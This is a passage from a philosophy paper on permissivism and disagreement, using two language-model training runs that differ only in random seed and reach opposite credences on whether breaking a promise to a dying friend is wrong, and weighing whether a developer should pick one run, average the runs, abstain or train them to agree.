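Titelbaum and Kopec argue that luck in which evidence we get is no less troubling than luck in which standards we use to assess it. White relies on the idea that evidence usually points to the truth, so that someone who gets her evidence by chance will still probably be right. They reply that there are infinitely many possible bodies of evidence, so "most" of them means little without some way of counting. True evidence that logically entails a claim can't mislead, but that doesn't help White, because any plausible set of rational standards will get those cases right. And for most of history, nearly all the evidence people had about the smallest bits of matter was badly misleading. The most defensible claim is that our evidence usually serves us well on ordinary, useful questions, and a permissivist can say the same about our standards. So either both kinds of luck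 are usually harmless, or both are a problem for anyone who thinks that rationality is about getting to the truth.

The argument is persuasive about ordinary questions. For the promise, the second possibility seems more likely, because moral evidence has often been misleading too. A model that learned only from the writings of a slave-owning society would have had plenty of testimony that slavery was acceptable.

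Bad luck with evidence is easier to correct than luck in standards, because more evidence can fix it. The model that learns about the coin can ask for the other corpus, read both sides and reconsider. A's model already has all the evidence that B's has, so it can't correct for the seed this way. More evidence of the same kind might even drive the two models further apart. This is a reason to take luck in standards more seriously, even if it does no more damage to rationality.

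### Can a permissive case survive being known?

Some philosophers accept that the same evidence can permit more than one attitude but deny that someone who knows this could rationally hold any one of them. Titelbaum and Kopec attribute this position to Stewart Cohen and Nathaniel Sharadin. Cohen writes that "Simply recognizing a rational credence different from my own is enough" to undermine one's credence. On his view, it does not matter whether anyone actually holds the other credence.

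If so, A and B could both be rational in their opposite verdicts only while neither knew that the other's verdict was rational too. Once someone explained the seed to A's model and convinced it that B's answer was equally rational, it would have to give up its 0.9. Even without being told, a capable model would probably have learned from its corpus how random seeds affect training, so it could work out that another seed might have reversed its verdict.

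Schoenfield finds it very implausible that people can never know they are in a permissive case, and thinks accepting this would mean giving up some of the reasons for being a permissivist. One of those reasons is that we seem able to recognise that thoughtful people disagree rationally about the dinosaurs. The claim that we can never know this would also, oddly, make A's model less able to hold a rational verdict the more it understood about rationality.

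Richard Feldman similarly argued that once you know there are other reasonable starting points, "you need a reason to prefer one over the other". Titelbaum and Kopec offer a permissivist two replies. She can say that her standards are the point of view from which she assesses reasons, so she doesn't need a reason for them. Or she can accept that she needs a reason but deny that it has to be evidence, since it might come from her goals. The second reply does little to help A and B, because their developer trained both for the same purpose, and any difference in their goals probably also comes from the seed.

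A belief can be rational even if the believer knows that the opposite belief would have been equally rational, at least when either belief would be sure to be true. *Doxastic Permissiveness and the Promise of Truth* describes Ian, who has a life-threatening illness and knows that he will survive if he believes he will and die if he believes he won't. Whichever belief he forms will be true, and he has no more reason to form one than the other. The paper argues that he may form either, even though he knows the other would be just as rational. The promise case is different, because a model's belief that breaking the promise is wrong doesn't make it wrong.

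Knowing that one's credence lies within a permitted range raises a further difficulty. Schultheis (2018), in *Belief and Evidence*, argues that permissivists face a special problem about how our ordinary attitudes relate to our attitudes about them. A problem of this kind can arise at the edge of a permitted range. Suppose A's model thinks that the evidence permits credences from about 0.1 to about 0.9, but isn't sure exactly where the limits are. Its own credence of 0.9 might be just outside them, whereas 0.8 would almost certainly be inside. Given its credence of 0.9, the model expects a squared-distance penalty of 0.09 if it stays and 0.10 if it moves to 0.8. By moving, it would lose very little expected accuracy and could be much surer of being rational, so staying at the edge looks unreasonable. A permissivist who ties each credence to a method can again deny that there is any such range.

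Comparing belief with action gives A's model only a partial defence. Learning that you grabbed a banana and not an orange by chance is no reason to put the banana down, and Jackson's defence of arbitrary belief relies on this comparison. But suppose there is medicine behind one of two doors, you have time to open only one, and you toss a coin. Opening the left door is reasonable even when you know the coin decided it, though being 90% confident that the medicine is there is not. If the seed worked like the coin, A's model could be excused for answering "wrong" when it had to answer, but not for its 0.9 confidence in that answer.

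How the model should respond therefore depends on exactly what it learns. Suppose it learns only that at least one of 99 other runs disagrees with it. If each run had an independent 10% chance of getting the promise wrong, the chance of at least one disagreement would be above 99.99% whether the model was right or wrong. The disagreement is therefore almost no evidence against its verdict, and Titelbaum and Kopec are right, against Cohen, that merely knowing that a rational opponent exists needn't change anything. Their Reasoning Room, where one person in ten always dissents, illustrates this. If the model learns instead that the 100 runs divided evenly, half of them are mistaken, and it has no independent reason to think that it is in the correct half. A credence of 0.9 is then very hard to defend, even if the model reached it rationally.

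## What should follow when the two runs disagree?

The models from runs A and B reached their credences of 0.9 and 0.1 separately. Suppose we now give each model the other's credence. Should either revise its own, and what should a developer who can release only one of them do?

Thomas Kelly thinks that when the evidence permits more than one opinion, meeting someone who disagrees is no reason to change your mind. Titelbaum and Kopec report his example of two people with the same evidence. One has a credence of 0.7 in a claim and the other a slightly lower one, and each admits that the other's credence is just as reasonable. Kelly thinks it would be wrong to require them to move closer together when they meet, because both already knew that both opinions were reasonable. White, who rejects permissivism, agrees that it has this consequence. If they are right, and the evidence about the promise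 permits both verdicts, A's model may reasonably stay at 0.9 after receiving B's verdict.

### The Reasoning Room

Titelbaum and Kopec answer Kelly with their Reasoning Room example, in which nine out of ten people get each question right and one gets it wrong. Nobody can predict who will be wrong, and in the long run each person is wrong 10% of the time. So someone in the room who concludes that a claim is true can reasonably have a credence of 0.9 in it, even though she is certain that someone else there disagrees.

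She then picks another person at random and learns that his credence is 0.1. If the claim is true, she is one of the nine, and only one of the nine other people disagrees with her, so she had a 1/9 chance of picking him. If the claim is false, she is the odd one out and was certain to pick someone who disagrees. Conditionalization gives

P(claim | he disagrees) = (1/9 × 0.9) / (1/9 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.1) = 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5

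If he had agreed with her, her credence would have risen to 1, because the odd one out never agrees with anyone. Before asking, she should have thought there was an 80% chance that he would agree.

Kelly is right that she learns nothing new about whether the opposite opinion is reasonable. But she does learn that a randomly chosen person holds it, which she had thought unlikely, and this is evidence about whether the claim is true.

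### Why the verdicts of two seeds cancel

When two people disagree, one of them can often find a reason to trust their own judgment more, such as having studied the subject for longer or knowing that the other is tired. There is no such reason when two runs differ only in their random seeds. The developer drew both seeds in the same way, and before training nobody knew anything about run A that wasn't equally true of run B. The runs are exchangeable, meaning that swapping their labels changes no probability.

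Titelbaum and Kopec don't discuss seeds, but we can extend their reasoning. Let H be the claim that breaking the promise is wrong. Suppose two runs disagree about H with probability d if H is true and with probability e if H is false. They can disagree in two ways: A says "wrong" and B says "permissible", or the reverse. Swapping the labels turns one into the other, so the two are equally likely and each has half of the total probability. The likelihood ratio for what actually happened is therefore

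(d/2) / (e/2) = d/e

If disagreement is equally likely whether or not H is true, this ratio is 1, and the disagreement should not change anyone's credence in H. Someone who had a credence of 0.7 before asking the models should still have 0.7 afterwards. This is the case in the Reasoning Room, where nine of the 45 possible pairs of people include the one who disagrees with the rest, so two people picked at random disagree 20% of the time whichever answer is correct.

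The result does not depend on how reliable the runs are, as long as they are equally reliable whether H is true or false. Opposite verdicts cancel as completely when both runs are right 99% of the time as when both are right 60% of the time. The result also does not depend on any prejudices A and B share from training on the same corpus. Those prejudices matter when the runs agree. If each run is right nine times out of ten and their mistakes are independent, two verdicts of "wrong" raise a credence of 0.5 to about 0.99. If the runs always make the same mistakes, the second verdict adds nothing and the credence should be 0.9.

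Disagreement might be more likely if breaking the promise is permissible than if it is wrong. Suppose the corpus praises people who keep promises so often that 90% of runs answer "wrong" if breaking the promise is wrong, but only 50% answer "permissible" if it is permissible. If the runs' mistakes are independent, they disagree 18% of the time in the first case and 50% in the second. The likelihood ratio is 0.36, so a credence of 0.5 that breaking the promise is wrong falls to about 0.26. The verdict "permissible" counts for more here because it goes against the corpus's bias. Nobody knows whether a real corpus has this kind of bias about promises to the dying, so a ratio of 1 is only a natural starting assumption.

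The same argument applies to the credences themselves, provided that we are as likely to get one run at 0.9 and one at 0.1 if H is true as if H is false. That is plausible because 0.9 and 0.1 are equally far from 0.5. If B's credence had been 0.4, we would have no similar reason to think that the two answers cancelled out.

### What A's model should do

The calculation is straightforward for a user who consults both models. It is harder for A's model, which reached its credence of 0.9 by weighing people's guilt and other considerations, not by checking how often training runs are right. It could treat B's verdict as no evidence about promises and keep its credence.

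But both verdicts came from the same process. If its verdicts are right nine times out of ten, B's verdict is strong evidence against H, and A's model should lower its confidence in H to 0.5. If its verdicts have no connection with the truth, B's verdict gives A's model no reason to change its confidence, but the model's own verdict has no connection with the truth either. Kelly's advice therefore seems safe for A's model only if nobody else has a reason to trust that model. A permissivist who follows Schoenfield would again reply that the model need not set aside its own reasoning.

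Moving to 0.5 doesn't show that 0.9 was irrational. A's model had less evidence before it received B's verdict, and 0.9 can fit that evidence without fitting the larger body it has now. Titelbaum and Kopec stress that people in the room change their credences without finding fault in their earlier ones. They also keep the same epistemic standards, which recommend 0.9 before the meeting and 0.5 after it. Similarly, someone who expects a dry day and then sees dark clouds can change her mind without admitting that her earlier expectation was unreasonable.

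A calculation that recommends 0.5 doesn't show that the models' earlier credences were rational. Titelbaum and Kopec cite David Christensen's distinction between disagreements in which people share standards but one has applied them badly, and disagreements in which each has correctly applied different standards. The calculation is the same in both cases. A defender of uniqueness can recommend 0.5 and say that at least one of the models made a mistake, though we can't tell which. A permissivist can also recommend 0.5 and say that neither model made a mistake.

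Defenders of uniqueness often worry that permissivism would leave rational people with disagreements they could never resolve. Titelbaum and Kopec reply that rational people with the same evidence may reach different conclusions alone and still agree once they have compared them. A and B do this if both move to 0.5.

### Picking the run with the preferred verdict

A developer usually has to release one model. White's example of a juror suggests that choosing the one whose morals she likes isn't harmless, even if both verdicts are rational. The juror is convinced that the defendant is guilty, but he thinks the evidence also permits believing that the defendant is innocent. If the opposite view is just as permissible, it is hard to see why he shouldn't vote against his own belief, which seems a terrible way to decide a trial.

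In *Impermissive Bayesianism* (2013), Meacham argues that White's 2005 arguments against permissivism fail. A permissivist can say that the juror should act on his own credence. If he is 90% sure that the defendant is guilty, he should expect an acquittal to be a mistake, whatever other people may rationally think. Even an intrapersonal permissivist can say that the juror's vote should match his belief.

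This reply doesn't obviously restrain the developer, because she is choosing between models and needn't share either one's credence. Suppose she trains ten runs, asks each about the promise, and releases one that answers "wrong". Suppose also that each run is right nine times out of ten and that their mistakes are independent. A single run is nine times as likely to answer "wrong" if the act is wrong as if it is permissible. But at least one of the ten will almost certainly answer "wrong" if the act is wrong, and there is a 65% chance that at least one will if it is permissible. The released model's verdict is therefore only about 1.5 times as likely if the act is wrong as if it is permissible. A user who began with a credence of 0.5 that the act is wrong should move to about 0.61 if they know how the developer chose the model, but would move to 0.9 if they don't.

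If the developer already had a firm opinion and picked a model that shared it, users would mostly be getting her opinion back, and the corpus would appear to support it. Her choice affects everyone who asks the model about promises, whereas the juror votes only once.

### Equally accurate models

Researchers who study multiplicity have a more favourable view of choosing between equally accurate models. Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, point out that developers can use this freedom to pursue other values. If two models predict equally well who will repay a loan, a lender can choose the one that treats men and women more equally. Black and her colleagues want developers to specify, justify and document such choices.

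This works for loans because repayment shows how accurate a model is, and fairness is a separate consideration. There is no record of correct moral verdicts, so the developer can't show that A's and B's models are equally accurate. If she chooses between them by their verdicts on the promise, she relies on her own answer to the question the model is supposed to help with. Choosing by a separate quality, such as how clearly a model explains the considerations on each side, would be closer to what Black and colleagues recommend.

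Black and colleagues also point out that it is hard to justify refusing someone a loan when an equally accurate model would have approved it. Similarly, a user could ask why she should accept A's verdict when only the random seed kept her from getting B's. Black and colleagues distinguish between choosing arbitrarily, without thinking about it, and choosing randomly, by deliberately leaving the decision to chance. A housing authority with too few homes may have good reasons for holding a lottery among people with equally strong claims. A developer who trains one run and releases it without considering other seeds has chosen arbitrarily.

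She could instead assign each user at random to one of many runs. This would prevent all users from getting the same mistaken verdict, but the expected number who get a mistaken verdict would be the same. A lottery suits people who compete for something scarce, but the users all want the true verdict and aren't competing for it.

Another option is to train several runs and keep the one that does best on a set of test questions. *Systemizing Multiplicity* warns that this can overfit, meaning the chosen run may have been lucky on those questions and may do no better on others. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, found this problem in medicine. They trained 50 models for each pairing of five medical image datasets with four types of neural network. The 50 differed only in the random initial weights of the last layer.

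Within one combination, the models' accuracies differed by up to 16%, yet statistical tests could distinguish only two of the 1,000 models from the best model in their group. Models that did well on the validation images, which developers normally use to choose a model, often did worse on the test images. Different models gave different diagnoses for between 1.2% and 50% of the images, depending on the combination. If validation scores are this unhelpful when correct diagnoses are available, a developer is unlikely to find the best moral seed with a few test dilemmas.

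### Averaging

The developer could average the two runs instead of choosing one. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (Eaton, Goel and colleagues, 2026) uses an identity that shows why this helps. The squared error of the average of two predictions equals the average of their squared errors, minus a quarter of the squared difference between them. For A and B, the average of the squared errors is 0.41 whichever verdict is true, and the squared difference is 0.64, so the average credence of 0.5 has a squared error of 0.41 − 0.16 = 0.25.

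| Credence the developer releases | Squared error if breaking the promise is wrong | Squared error if it is permissible |
|---|---|---|
| A's 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| B's 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| One of the two, picked at random | 0.41 on average | 0.41 on average |
| The average, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

So averaging is better than picking a run at random, even if nobody ever learns which verdict is true. Picking the right run would be better still, but the developer has no independent way to tell which run that is.

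With more runs, the method of combining them matters. Suppose 70 runs have a credence of 0.9 that the act is wrong and 30 have 0.1. The simple average is 0.66. Multiplying the odds, which worked for the reader with two columnists, would leave 40 factors of 9 after cancellation, giving odds of more than 10³⁸ to 1 that the act is wrong. That would be absurd, because it treats 100 readings of one corpus as 100 independent sources. A simple average avoids this, though it can be too cautious if the runs have some independent information.

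Averaging the two runs' credences assumes very little about uniqueness, the view that a body of evidence supports only one rational credence. If uniqueness is true, the average may not be the rational credence, but it limits the effect of a bad seed. Permissivists may object that perhaps no rational method gives a credence of 0.5 on the original evidence, but they can still accept 0.5 as a response to the larger body of evidence that includes the runs' verdicts.

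Averaging also lets the developer be cautious without distorting the credence. Suppose she thinks that wrongly encouraging someone to break a promise is twice as bad as wrongly discouraging it. With a credence of 0.5, she can have the model advise against breaking the promise while expressing uncertainty. If she instead releases A's model out of caution, users get the same advice, but with a confidence of 0.9 that she has no grounds for.

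### Abstaining

The developer could also have the model decline to give a verdict when the runs disagree too much. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measure this with self-consistency, the probability that two models from the same training process give the same answer about a case. If B₁ of B models give one answer and B₀ give the other, the estimate is

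1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1))

In one study, researchers trained 100 simple models to predict which prisoners would reoffend, giving each a different random sample of the training data. They measured self-consistency, the share of pairs of models that agree about a person. All 100 models agreed about one person, giving a score of 1, and they split evenly about another, giving a score of about 0.5. These models differed in their data, whereas A and B differ only in their random seeds, but the same measure works for seeds. With only two runs the score is always 0 or 1, so a developer would need many more runs to get a useful estimate.

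Cooper and colleagues combine the models by majority vote and abstain when self-consistency is below a threshold, which they set at 0.75 in their examples. At that threshold, at least 86 of 100 runs would have to agree. A 70–30 split about the promise gives a self-consistency of 0.58, so the combined model would decline to answer. On one standard dataset, their method was wrong in 8% of the cases it answered and would have been wrong in about 40% of those where it abstained. But with the prisoner data, it would have abstained in almost half of the cases.

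The measure doesn't depend on the correct answers, which makes it usable for moral questions. For the same reason, it can't detect a mistake that every run makes. Lockfisch and colleagues found images that all their models misdiagnosed in the same way. They also discuss a result that if a group of runs is well calibrated, two runs disagree about as often as one run is mistaken. In a well-calibrated group, for example, about 70% of the cases that 70% of runs call diseased are diseased. If moral verdicts were calibrated this way, developers could estimate how often they are mistaken by counting disagreements. But developers would first have to know that about 70% of the acts that 70% of runs call wrong are wrong, and they can't check this without the correct answers.

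Abstaining fits most easily with Feldman's view that people should suspend judgment when the evidence is balanced. But the runs might disagree because some assess clear evidence badly, so a defender of uniqueness needn't conclude that suspending judgment is the rational response. A permissivist can treat abstention as a policy for giving advice and still call both verdicts rational. In medicine, the model can pass difficult cases to an expert. There is no comparable expert on promises to the dying, so the person holding the savings has to decide, and may find the arguments on each side more useful than a verdict.

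### Training the runs to agree

Developers may be able to prevent much of the disagreement. Lockfisch and colleagues compared a smaller and a larger version of the same network. On breast ultrasound images, the larger version raised average accuracy from 84.7% to 89.1%, and the share of images on which all 50 models agreed rose by 12.8 percentage points. On X-rays, neither accuracy nor agreement changed much. The larger networks agreed more when they also got more answers right, so we can't assume that size alone would reduce disagreement on a dilemma that the training data leaves unsettled.

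Eaton and colleagues prove that some training methods make independently trained models agree as closely as a developer likes. One method is stacking, which trains k models and then fits a weighted combination of their predictions. If two developers do this separately, the expected squared difference between their results is at most 4 × (R(k) − R(2k)), where R(k) is the expected squared error of a combination of k models. For example, if the error is 0.200 with 10 models and would be 0.195 with 20, the expected squared difference between two separate combinations of 10 is at most 0.02, so their predictions typically differ by about 0.14 or less. The two results therefore agree closely when doubling the number of models would hardly reduce the error.

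Similar results hold for neural networks if the developer also searches for the best architecture of a given size. The proof assumes that training gets close to the lowest error possible at that size, which nobody can guarantee for a language model. The result also concerns the average difference over many questions, so two models could satisfy it and still disagree sharply about a rare dilemma.

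Models can agree in this way without being accurate. Eaton and colleagues describe a case where nearly all the available models are useless and one rare model is perfect. Combinations of a few models would agree closely with each other but predict badly, because doubling the number of models in a combination would rarely bring in the perfect one. So a defender of uniqueness couldn't treat agreement between the runs as a sign that they had found the one rational verdict.

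Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) raise a related doubt about scarce resources in *Allocation Multiplicity*. When qualified candidates outnumber places, many allocations are equally good, and a set of equally accurate models may not include all of them. The models can also share a bias, so that they all rate some qualified people as risky. The dying friend's savings are a scarce resource too. All the runs might agree on "wrong" or "permissible" without accounting for a smaller memorial that would leave some money for medical care, because few writers in the corpus mention it. Training the runs until they agreed would also have removed the disagreement that might have prompted the developer to look for such an option.
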